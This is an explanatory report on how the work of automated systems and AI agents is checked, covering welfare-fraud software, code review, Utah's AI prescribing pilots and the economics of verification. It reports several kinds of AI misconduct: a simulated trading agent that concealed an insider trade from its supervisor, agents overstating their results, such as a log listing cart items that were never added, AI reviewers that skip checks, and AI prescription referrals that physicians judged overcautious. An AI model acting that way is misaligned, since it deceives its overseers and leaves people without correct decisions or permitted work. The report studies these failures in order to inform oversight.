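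Raji and colleagues argue that debates about fairness, explanation and misuse often take for granted that the product works at all. They divide failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems after launch and false claims by sellers. For false claims, they point to existing consumer protection law, which lets the Federal Trade Commission act against a misleading claim without proving that the seller meant to deceive.

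Whether a product works often depends on what it replaces. Raji and colleagues consider many predictive policing tools practically impossible because nobody has accurate data on all crimes. Yet in the Los Angeles trial, PredPol's method predicted reported crimes better than police analysts did. Both findings can be true because reported crimes are only part of all crimes, and a department needs to know which it is predicting. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that developers answer such questions when deciding whether to build a system at all.

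### How checks returned

Courts stopped income averaging in Australia only after the department had avoided several chances to settle whether it was lawful. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice said that averaging tax data was unlawful, but nobody had the advice completed or acted on it. When a recipient named Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated the debt as zero instead of defending its method. The case still led the department to seek the Solicitor-General's advice, which went against averaging. The government then settled a second case, *Amato*, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. In its response to the Royal Commission, the government acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before.

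In Michigan, the agency's director turned off automatic fraud decisions because of warnings from the agency's own staff. Federal officials and state auditors then pressed for better procedures, and a lawsuit led to a review of the old findings. Indiana's governor canceled the IBM contract after two years of complaints and returned decisions to local offices. In document review, judges and opposing lawyers required tests before the parties relied on the results.

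Journalists have been most important in health insurance. Their reports on Cigna and UnitedHealth preceded lawsuits and a series of state laws requiring doctors to review refusals more closely, but nobody has established how much more time doctors spend on the files. A public-records lawsuit has produced most of the outside evidence on WISeR, alongside the government's own audits. Press coverage was not enough in Australia, where the government kept using income averaging for almost three years after the false debts were widely reported.

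In policing, no one restored the missing checks. An inspector general's criticism helped end the LASER program in Los Angeles, and Chicago dropped its list after a federal grant expired. Neither city found out whether its scores could have worked with better testing.

Operators corrected problems fastest when they suffered the losses themselves and could see them. Credit card lenders adjust their scorecards when too many customers default, and Amsterdam stopped its pilot within months because the results were politically dangerous. Mortgage lenders that had sold their loans had less reason to look for losses, and many discovered the cost of unverified incomes only when buyers tried to return the loans in 2007.

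## How the work of AI agents is checked in 2026

A credit score or a fraud finding is a single result, and the operator can test the method behind it on old cases. An AI agent reaches its result through many steps, and its next task may be nothing like the last. A reviewer has to decide whether to check the agent's plan, actions, sources, final result, or all of them.

### What there is to check

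Suppose a parent asks an agent how much a family of four would save with annual passes to an aquarium if they visit four times a year. The agent first makes a plan, which will be wrong if it overlooks that toddlers may get in free. It then copies prices from web pages, some of which may be out of date. If the agent gives only "$40" as its answer, the parent cannot tell whether any of these steps went wrong.

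Many agents keep a record of their steps, called a trace. In *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) point out that traces are usually too long for a person to review, and that a model's account of its reasoning does not reliably show how it reached its answer. A reviewer can tell whether a cited source supports a claim only by opening it. Lotz and Wenzel cite a finding that, for current models with web search, roughly a quarter to a half of citations led to a real source on the right topic that did not support the specific claim.

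Validation is also harder for agents. A laboratory can test a blood analyzer against reference samples and then trust it, because the machine does the same job every day. An agent that works on research questions gets a different job each time. Its developers can validate individual tools, such as a database query, but that does not test the agent's choice of tool and inputs. Verification therefore depends more on case checks.

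Outsiders often lack the records they would need to check an AI agent's work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research, mostly in computing. The developers of 83% of the systems had released the code, but only 38% had released the traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run.

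### Whether reviewers catch the errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how well users check an agent that browses the web. In the first, employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, which displays the agent's plan, each action and screenshots, and lets the user step in at any point. Participants working with the agent got the aquarium question wrong in 10 of 12 attempts, failed to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site in 5 of 10, and failed to put a pizza in an online cart in 1 of 9. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

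The second study gave people a finished task and asked whether the answer was correct. They saw one of three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the process, a set of citations, or a list of the task's requirements. People found the fewest errors with the flowchart and the most with the list of requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

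For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right with the new interface than without it. In the cost rule, the interface lowered *v*, the cost of a check, but had little effect on *r*, the errors the check prevents. The finding about speed is firmer than the one about accuracy, because twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy.

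People also miss many errors in other people's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes trials of scientific peer review. In one, 203 reviewers caught only about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% overlooked that the conclusions did not follow from the results. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly. A reviewer can therefore wrongly approve an agent's work even when it is not unusually deceptive.

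Operators can also have one AI check another, which is cheaper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that an agent's audit and a human audit of 340 statistical claims agreed 86% of the time, and that a third check of the disagreements found mistakes in both audits. Agents that reviewed 72 student research projects reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation.

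AI reviewers may also skip checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reviewed AI-written drafts of a brief on company earnings. The model was told how often such drafts were wrong and could look up lines in the companies' financial statements. In 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or nine. It switched from checking nothing to checking thoroughly somewhere between stated error rates of 2% and 5%. The experiment tested only one model, but a reviewer that behaves this way will let every error through once the drafts are good enough.

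### Tests and code review in software

Software has the best checks and the most data. A programmer or an agent submits a change as a "pull request", automated tests run on it, and a reviewer reads it before someone merges it into the main code. The tests cost little to run and do not depend on the agent's assessment of its work, which can be badly wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all its trials but solved the task in only 44% of them, as judged by an outside test. Agents also write tests, and a person then has to judge whether those tests check the right thing.

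How often a person reads agent-written code is uncertain. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent-written and human-written changes in the same public projects. About 71% of the agent-written changes had a recorded review. The table divides the reviewed changes by who reviewed them.

| Reviewer | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 58% | 53% |
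| AI and people | 34% | 22% |
| People only | 8% | 25% |

By these figures, a person left a recorded review on only about 30% of agent-written changes. Some maintainers may have read a change without commenting. But about a quarter of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written changes, so some of the recorded activity was directing the agent rather than checking its work.

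*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results from a different sample. Among agent-written changes that projects merged, the share with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which is the usual rate for human-written code. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who reviewed an agent's change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

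Reviews may also become less thorough. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes on the code-sharing site GitHub during seven months of 2025. The typical reviewer handled 17 of these changes, and 52 people handled 50 or more, not counting human-written code. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours.

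Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became used to approving agents' code under a growing workload. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, the study has no measure of code quality, and if the agents improved, approving more of their work with fewer comments was sensible. The researchers found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which is evidence against improvement as the explanation, but experience grows over time, so the two are hard to separate. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found the same pattern in the same dataset, so it adds little independent support.

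These results and those of Agarwal and colleagues could both be right, although Agarwal and colleagues treat them as conflicting. A project can review more of its agents' changes while giving each one less attention. The periods also hardly overlap, since the reviews Yu and colleagues studied ended around the time unreviewed changes began to decline.

Several studies summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that projects reject agents' changes more often than people's. In one set of rejected changes that researchers classified by hand, the main causes were that reviewers abandoned the change, that it duplicated other work, or that it failed to build or pass tests. Larger changes fared worse. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 40,214 changes and found that the submitter's characteristics best predicted whether a project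 accepted a change, for both agents and people.

A rejection rate does not measure how many changes are defective, just as the appeal reversal rate did not measure how often insurers made errors. Projects may reject correct code because it duplicates another change, or merge code with a bug that nobody has found. The same caution applies to a comparison in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026). Among changes that received comments but no formal verdict, projects merged 68% of those that only people had reviewed and 45% of those that only AI had reviewed. The paper suggests that human involvement improves the outcome, but people may also choose to review the more promising changes.

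Writing code faster can shift work to reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. At that rate, a team that reviews 100 human-written changes a week would need about 2.1 times as many rounds if agents added another 100 changes, mostly because of the extra volume. Without more reviewers, each change would have to wait longer or get less attention.

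### Government agencies after staffing cuts

At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, rejected the usual advice to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who oversees what the AI does. He called this oversight "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas wanted agents to do the work and then report back.

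Rojas proposed giving agents "minimal privileges, minimal role" and letting them run without a person only where the agency had a good risk management framework, had analyzed its networks, and had a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. The department would continuously monitor its networks and tools on "zero trust" principles, under which every user and program must prove that it should have access before getting it. Rojas also called for regulation of AI.

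These safeguards limit the damage a faulty agent can do. For example, an agent with no access to the payments database cannot send a wrong payment. But an agent can miscalculate a family's food benefits without exceeding its permissions, and network monitoring would not detect the error. Rojas was also speaking about how the department should work, so the remark is not evidence that it has dropped human review of any particular decision.

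At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view and favored keeping humans in the loop. Phogat compared deploying AI to handing a child a gun, in that whoever does so remains responsible for the consequences. This argument about responsibility does not address who would check the AI's work in an agency that has lost its staff.

Some states already let software decide some cases. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that the Kansas labor department's new system adjudicates some cases automatically so that employees can concentrate on those that need judgment. About 90% of people seeking help can now get it online, and training a new employee takes two weeks instead of eight. These figures measure speed and access, but not how often the automatic decisions are right or whether the software recognizes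 the cases that need judgment. Michigan neglected both questions with its own unemployment system.

Applicants also use AI, which adds to the work of reviewing applications. Lotz and Wenzel write that national and international research funders are receiving a flood of proposals because AI lets researchers produce them faster than ever, and that funders can hardly evaluate them all without using AI themselves. They also cite an American analysis in which AI-assisted proposals were closer in content to previously funded ideas. This evidence concerns research grants and does not measure how much of the increase AI caused. Benefit offices may see a smaller increase, since people apply for unemployment pay when they lose a job, however easy the form is to fill in.

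A rise in applications can weaken checking even if nobody decides to weaken it. An office with 400 staff hours and 200 applications a week can spend two hours on each. If applications double, it can spend only one. Lotz and Wenzel say AI could reduce the load if researchers used it to compare their ideas with the literature and dropped proposals that offer little new. But they warn against leaving AI to assess what AI has written.

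### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules for a company testing a product. Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments under such an arrangement on October 5, 2026. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the AI can prescribe a topical medicine without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a report for Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of physician review.

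For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it. From then until about the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterward. In the last stage, a physician checks only a sample, weekly according to Becker's. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, puts the sample at 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI escalated. It adds that two physicians independently review each of the first 100 prescriptions. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

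In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical advisor said the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but that figure does not show how many the AI got right. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service, so the company bears some of the loss from its errors. The agreement runs for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement.

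In Utah, an AI from Doctronic has handled renewals of 191 common drugs since January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months, when a physician still reviewed everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the request. At least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97% of cases. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

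The refill system would pass the acne pilot's 95% test on the second of those agreement figures but not the first, so the result depends on how a company counts agreement. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might not have known to ask either, much as Indiana's state employees could not see that a contractor had lost a pay slip.

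In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the refill pilot, but officials refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) argues that the program was already safe because a physician reviewed every refill, and that the AI would have to prove consistently safe before physicians stopped doing so. In the final phase, physicians would review only random samples. ACP, a physicians' association, objects that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits.

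### What a sample can detect

Both pilots are meant to end with physicians checking samples, so their safety will depend partly on the size of those samples. If an AI makes errors at a rate *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains none of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With an error rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no error in 50 checked cases is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The table gives this chance for other sample sizes.

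| Cases checked | Error rate 5% | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 60% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | Almost 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 500 | Almost 0 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 3,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 5% |

A sample of 50 with no errors is good evidence that the error rate is below about 6%, and weak evidence that it is below 1%. Reviewing all of the first 500 acne patients would very probably expose an error that affects one patient in 100. But a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not be absent from that group, so "no serious adverse events" is a weak test for harms that rare. In the agreement test, an AI that physicians would agree with only 92% of the time in the long run still has about an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100.

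Suppose that in the last stage the AI issues 500 prescriptions a month, of which 1% are wrong, and a physician checks 50. Five patients a month get a wrong prescription. The physician has about a 40% chance each month of seeing at least one of the errors, so finding the first takes two and a half months on average. By then, about a dozen patients have received a wrong prescription. The sample helps validate the system because it can reveal a problem, but no physician checks the other 90% of prescriptions. Reviewing every side effect helps with harm that patients notice, but is less useful when a medicine does not work.

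The calculation also assumes that the physician recognizes every error in the sample. If physicians caught only a third of the errors, as the 203 reviewers in the peer review trial did, they would find none in a sample of 50 about 85% of the time.

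## What the past cases predict for AI agents

Suppose a person does a task for $100 and a reviewer checks the result for $10. The check makes up 9% of the total cost. If an AI agent does the same task for $1, the same check makes up 91%, so a manager looking for savings will notice it first.

But the check is worth as much as before. Under the cost rule, its value depends on how many errors it prevents and how much harm each would do, not on the price of the work. If it prevents 3 errors in every 100 tasks and each would do $1,000 of harm, it is worth $30 per task, whether the task costs $100 or $1. That figure changes only if the agent makes more or fewer errors than the person did. If the agent errs in fewer than 1 task in 100, the $10 check is no longer worth making.

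Cheap work can also put pressure on checking by increasing the number of tasks and making low-value ones worth ordering. A firm that ordered 1,000 tasks a month from people, at $10 a check, spent $10,000 on checking. If it orders 20,000 from agents, checking them all costs $200,000, and the old budget covers only one task in 20. Some of the new tasks may be worth only $5 to the firm, so it would not order them if each needed a $10 check. For those tasks, as with Australia's unreviewed files, the choice is between unchecked work and no work.

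Automation also puts a separate price on checks that workers used to make as part of their jobs. Indiana's caseworkers noticed missing pay slips while doing other work, at no extra cost to the state. A firm that bears a tenth of the loss values the $10 check at $3, so it never had a financial reason to buy it. Once an agent does the work, someone has to decide whether to pay for that check, perhaps for the first time.

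Checking an AI's output can cost far more than producing it. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written misinformation, estimates that two inexpensive models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while fact-checking it with an AI agent cost more than 20 cents. Across all the models, web searches accounted for about two-thirds of the fact-checking cost on average.

### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

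Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this imbalance. They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest and number them from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the cost of automating task *i* is

*i* / *K*

where *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is

*w* × *t* / *E*

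where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and *E* is the reviewer's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years. Computing power grows quickly and lowers the first cost. The second depends on human experience, which grows slowly.

An organization automates a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result when the check costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for a check. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. In the invented example below, people can initially afford to verify 60% of tasks, spread evenly from easy to hard. Computing power then doubles.

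| Zone | Agent cheaper than a person | Check affordable | Share of tasks before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 30% | 60% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 20% | 40% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 20% | 0% |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. In the example, the gap rises from −10 to 40 percentage points. A fifth of all tasks are already in the runaway risk zone while the gap is still negative, so the size of that zone is a better measure of the danger, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge.

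Organizations could leave the tasks in that zone to people. The model explains why many would not. In simplified notation, a firm chooses the verification budget *B* that minimizes

*C*(*B*) + ℓ × *m* × *u*(*B*) × *N*

Here *C* is what the firm spends on verification, *N* is the amount of work its agents do, *u* is the share of that work nobody verifies, and *m* measures how far the agents depart from what people wanted. The price the firm pays for the resulting harm is ℓ, which corresponds to the operator's share of the loss in the cost rule. Spending more on verification raises the first term and lowers the second. If ℓ is close to zero, the second term almost disappears and the firm spends as little on verification as it can.

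Competition can make this worse. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) models buyers who stop checking once a check costs more than its expected benefit. They then pay the same for careful and careless work, so the careful producers, whose costs are higher, leave the market.

Catalini and colleagues add that automation can erode the skill of the reviewers. People gain experience from ordinary work and from deliberate practice, and lose it over time. The long-run level is

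*E* = (hours of work + hours of practice) / rate of loss

If agents take over half the ordinary work and nobody practices, experience eventually falls by half. At the same wage, a check that cost $10 then costs $20. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop" because beginners lose the routine work through which they would have learned to review.

### How well the assumptions fit

The model is theoretical and does not estimate wages, budgets or error rates from data. Its central claim, that firms verify less when others bear the harm, fits the record of benefit agencies and mortgage lenders. Some of the model's other assumptions fit that record less well.

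How long an error takes to emerge often has little to do with how much it costs to check, although the verification formula treats slow-emerging errors as expensive to check. Robodebt took years to become a public loss, but an officer could find out a person's fortnightly pay by asking the employer. The department dropped a check it knew how to make, so a faster way of learning the truth would not have been the main remedy.

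Sampling can also do more than the model assumes. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to fall back on samples when they have more work than their reviewers can check, and count this as a decline in verification. But a random sample of 1,500 emails measures the error rate among 9 million emails about as precisely as among 90,000. Validation can therefore keep up with volume in a way that case checks can't, since each case check covers only one task, provided the tasks are similar enough for one error rate to describe them.

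Higher volume also does not necessarily weaken checking, even in the model. As long as ℓ is above zero, a firm with more agents has more to lose and chooses a larger verification budget. Credit card lenders behaved this way when they moved from individual judgment to scoring large numbers of applicants. Checking fails to keep up with volume when someone has fixed the budget in advance, as a legislature does for an agency, or when others bear the harm.

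However, an operator that bears the loss can still fail to catch errors in time. One of the paper's examples is Zillow's home-buying business, which collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model overvalued houses, even though Zillow was spending its own money. Bearing a large share of the loss gives an operator a reason to check, but the operator may check the wrong thing or learn of the error too late.

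### Cheaper checking

AI may also lower the cost of verification. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make 2,458 decisions about whether agents' research reports and coding sessions met specific requirements. On a scale where random guessing scores 50 and perfect accuracy scores 100, the best model on the reports scored 94.7, compared with an average of 94.5 for human annotators. A different model led on coding with 89.4, compared with 90.5 for the annotators. Labeling the whole set took about 500 hours of skilled human work.

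The AI checks cost almost nothing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested models that return only a choice and a confidence score. One made about 5,000 judgments in 29 seconds for six cents. The most expensive general-purpose model in the main comparison cost 325 times as much, or less than half a cent per judgment.

In software, AI can write the tests as well as the code. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) analyzed more than 200,000 files and found that agents' tests were about as strict as people's and covered more unusual inputs, such as zeros and missing values. The agents' tests were also more likely to pass on one run and fail on the next.

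Machine-checked proofs offer the strongest verification because a program confirms each step of a proof written in a formal language, regardless of how the AI found the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people intended, and few decisions about invoices or benefits can be stated as theorems.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that better AI is unlikely to close the gap between producing papers and checking them. Better AI lets one person produce many more plausible papers, but each one still needs its own check. Some people will also keep using less reliable systems. The argument is strongest for complex scientific claims and weaker for code, where the same automated tests can run on every change.

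### Shared errors

Catalini and colleagues object that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Their model multiplies the rate at which agents drift from human intent by a penalty "much greater than 1" when AI does the verifying, but they assume this number rather than estimate it.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a coding agent that misunderstands a specification, then writes both the program and its tests from that misunderstanding, so the tests pass even though the program is wrong. A separate testing agent helps only if it does not pick up the mistake from the first agent's code or explanations. The paper leaves open whether the tester also needs to be a different model. Michigan's investigators had a similar problem when they applied the same wage-averaging rule as the software.

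Agents' own tests are weak evidence that their work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to programs in stages. When their own final tests passed, the work passed a hidden set of tests only 52.7% of the time. Among attempts at the same stage, the rate was 52.9% when the agent's tests passed and 47.9% when they failed, so the agent's test results barely helped predict the hidden ones. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) classified failures of self-checking in engineering simulations. In 71 of these failures (28.5%), the code and the calculation meant to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. Other failures had simpler causes, such as tests that left out relevant cases.

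More tests don't necessarily help. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a trial at Meta in which 57% of AI-written tests passed reliably and only 25% covered any code that existing tests had missed. Meta filtered out the rest before recommending any to programmers. AI-written checks can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 checks with unjustified restrictions. For eight of them, the AI had tried its check only on solutions that the restriction allowed, so it never noticed the problem. A check like that in a benefits office would refuse eligible people.

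Using a different model helps, but the evidence conflicts on how much. Rao and Callison-Burch found that general-purpose models repeated one decision model's most confident errors 96% of the time, when about 50% would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding.

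Even those lower figures are probably higher than chance would produce. If overlap means the percentage of errors made by either model that were made by both, models with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. By that definition, a second model would still have caught roughly two-thirds of the first one's errors. All three studies compare models doing the same job, so they don't directly measure how often a checker misses an agent's mistakes.

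An operator that misjudges how many of an agent's mistakes an AI checker shares can drop a valuable human review. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong. The checker misses 10 of these errors if its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, and 90 if it shares most of them. A person then reviews all the tasks for $10 each and catches half of the remaining errors, which is 5 in the first case and 45 in the second. If each error does $1,000 of harm, the human review is worth $5 a task in the first case and $45 in the second. An operator that wrongly assumes the first case will cancel a review worth more than four times its price.

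The AI check is worth making in both cases, because it costs less than a cent and catches at least 10 errors. The risk comes from what the operator removes afterward. Operators can also save money on the AI check itself by having a model check several requirements at once. When Peng and colleagues tried this with four or five requirements, every model they tested became less accurate on coding, often by ten points or more.

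### Slow adoption where stakes are high

If organizations introduce agents slowly in dangerous settings, they will have time to build better checks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argued that safety concerns can delay adoption in high-stakes uses by decades.

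Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, expect a firm to keep evidence, review and sign-off under its own control when checking is costly and responsibility is hard to transfer, even if it lets an outside agent do the rest. An accounting firm might hand over the extraction of figures from documents but keep the audit opinion. Catalini and colleagues also start from a high cost of checking, but they predict unverified deployment. The two predictions are compatible because an accounting firm that signs an audit opinion has to defend it later, while the operator in Catalini and colleagues' scenario passes the harm on to others.

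The record suggests that adoption is slow when the stakes are high for the operator or its regulator, as in Utah's prescription pilots, with their staged reviews. High stakes for the people affected did not much slow Indiana, Michigan, Australia or Medicare. The first three automated quickly although a wrong decision could leave someone without food or medicine, and Medicare launched WISeR when one vendor's software was still incomplete.

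Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If agents improve fastest where results are easy to check, automation will spread first through the safe industrial zone, and the runaway risk zone will grow more slowly than in the example above. But an organization can use an agent for open-ended work before the agent is good at it, and weak checking makes the agent's poor work harder to notice.

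### Where checks should hold and where they should fall

The past cases support predictions that hold under particular conditions, but not a single forecast for all AI agents. Because these predictions are based on about ten cases that are not a random sample, the table lists an observation that would count against each prediction.

| Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
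| Operators that bear most of the loss keep or add checks when they adopt agents | Many such operators cut checks and do not restore them after losing money |
| Operators check more for errors that appear quickly than for errors that stay hidden | Without a legal duty, operators spend as much looking for hidden errors as for visible ones |
| Checks are stronger when an opponent has the means to object | Operators sample decisions about tenants and patients as thoroughly as those that affect large companies |
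| When others bear the loss and volume grows, required human sign-off survives but takes less time | Review time per case holds steady for several years as volume grows |
| Operators use cheap AI checks to replace human checks, not to supplement them | Operators that add AI checks keep their human samples at the old size |

**Payments.** A company whose agent pays invoices loses its own money when it pays too much, and its accountants can find the mistake when they reconcile the books. If the agent pays too little, suppliers will complain. If a $10 check prevents 2 wrong payments in every 100, and the company cannot recover wrong payments, the check is worthwhile for payments above $500. Companies will therefore probably check large payments individually and sample small ones. The forecast is less hopeful for agents that shop for consumers, if the company running the agent can leave the customer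 to pay for a wrong purchase. The forecast for businesses would be wrong if they stopped checking large payments and did not start again after losing money.

**Benefit decisions.** Agencies lose money on overpayments but almost none on wrongful refusals, so they will probably use agents to look for overpayments and put much less effort into finding wrongful refusals. Where the law requires an employee to approve each refusal, employees will probably still do so but spend less time on each one. If several states began publishing error rates from random samples of refusals without a court or federal agency requiring it, that would be evidence against this prediction.

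**Code.** The past cases predict that companies will run more automated tests and monitor their systems more closely, because tests are cheap and a change that crashes a company's website loses it money within minutes. They also predict that companies will look less hard for security flaws unless large customers insist, because a flaw can stay hidden for years and then mainly hurt customers whose data leaks. People are also expected to read a smaller share of routine changes, although the recent fall in agent-written changes merged without human review is evidence against this. The prediction will have failed for code if independent human review keeps rising and reviewers spend as long on each change as before.

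### How agents differ from the older systems

A faulty rule in Michigan's software affected only Michigan, but thousands of organizations may run agents on the same model, so one weakness can produce the same error in many places at once. The supplier can also update the model, after which an operator's earlier tests may no longer apply. Lenders re-estimated their scorecards every couple of years, but operators would need to retest agents far more often.

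An AI agent's rules are harder to find than those of MiDAS, which applied written decision rules that auditors and courts could eventually examine. An employee can now tell an agent in a sentence when to escalate a claim or how to rank suppliers. Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulation of such instructions "rule debt" because the instructions have no formal owner, version history or test record, and the organization must eventually sort them out. An auditor looking for a rule like wage averaging might have to search thousands of prompts.

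Unlike scorecards, agents may also mislead the people who check them by hiding the reasons for what they did. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, made an illegal insider trade and, without being told to deceive, concealed the real reason from its supervisor. Newer models behave differently, but an operator cannot assume that an agent's account of its work is complete.

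Some differences between AI agents and the earlier systems favor better checking. Michigan and Australia dropped their inquiries because the work took too much staff time, but an agent might do it for very little money, so such checks could return. In the example at the start of this reference, an agency refused to make a $40 telephone call that was worth only $18 to it. If an agent could make the call for 50 cents and prevent the same errors, the agency would gain by checking every claim, even though it still bore only a tenth of the loss from errors.

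Agents could also make it easier to appeal. Few people do, partly because they do not know how. If a claimant's agent can read the refusal, gather the pay slips and write the appeal for a dollar, more people will appeal wrongful refusals and the agency will bear a larger share of the loss. The agency might respond with an agent that rejects appeals just as cheaply, so the benefit depends on whether someone independent decides them.

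### Liability, insurance and audits

Liability raises the operator's share of the loss only to the extent that victims collect damages. Suppose a wrong decision does $1,000 of harm and the law entitles the victim to all of it. If 1 victim in 50 makes a successful claim, the operator expects to pay $20 per error, or 2% of the loss. Damages of 50 times the harm would make up the difference on average, but courts rarely award that much. Liability is therefore more promising for large, obvious losses than for small wrongful refusals that people seldom contest.

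An agent's mistake may also involve the company that built the model, the company that turned it into a product, and the operator that gave it instructions. A contract can move the loss from one to another, but a party that pays for none of the errors has less reason to prevent them, whether by fixing the model or by checking its own instructions. Each should pay for the errors it can prevent most cheaply, though working out which those are may take a long lawsuit, as it did in Indiana's dispute with IBM.

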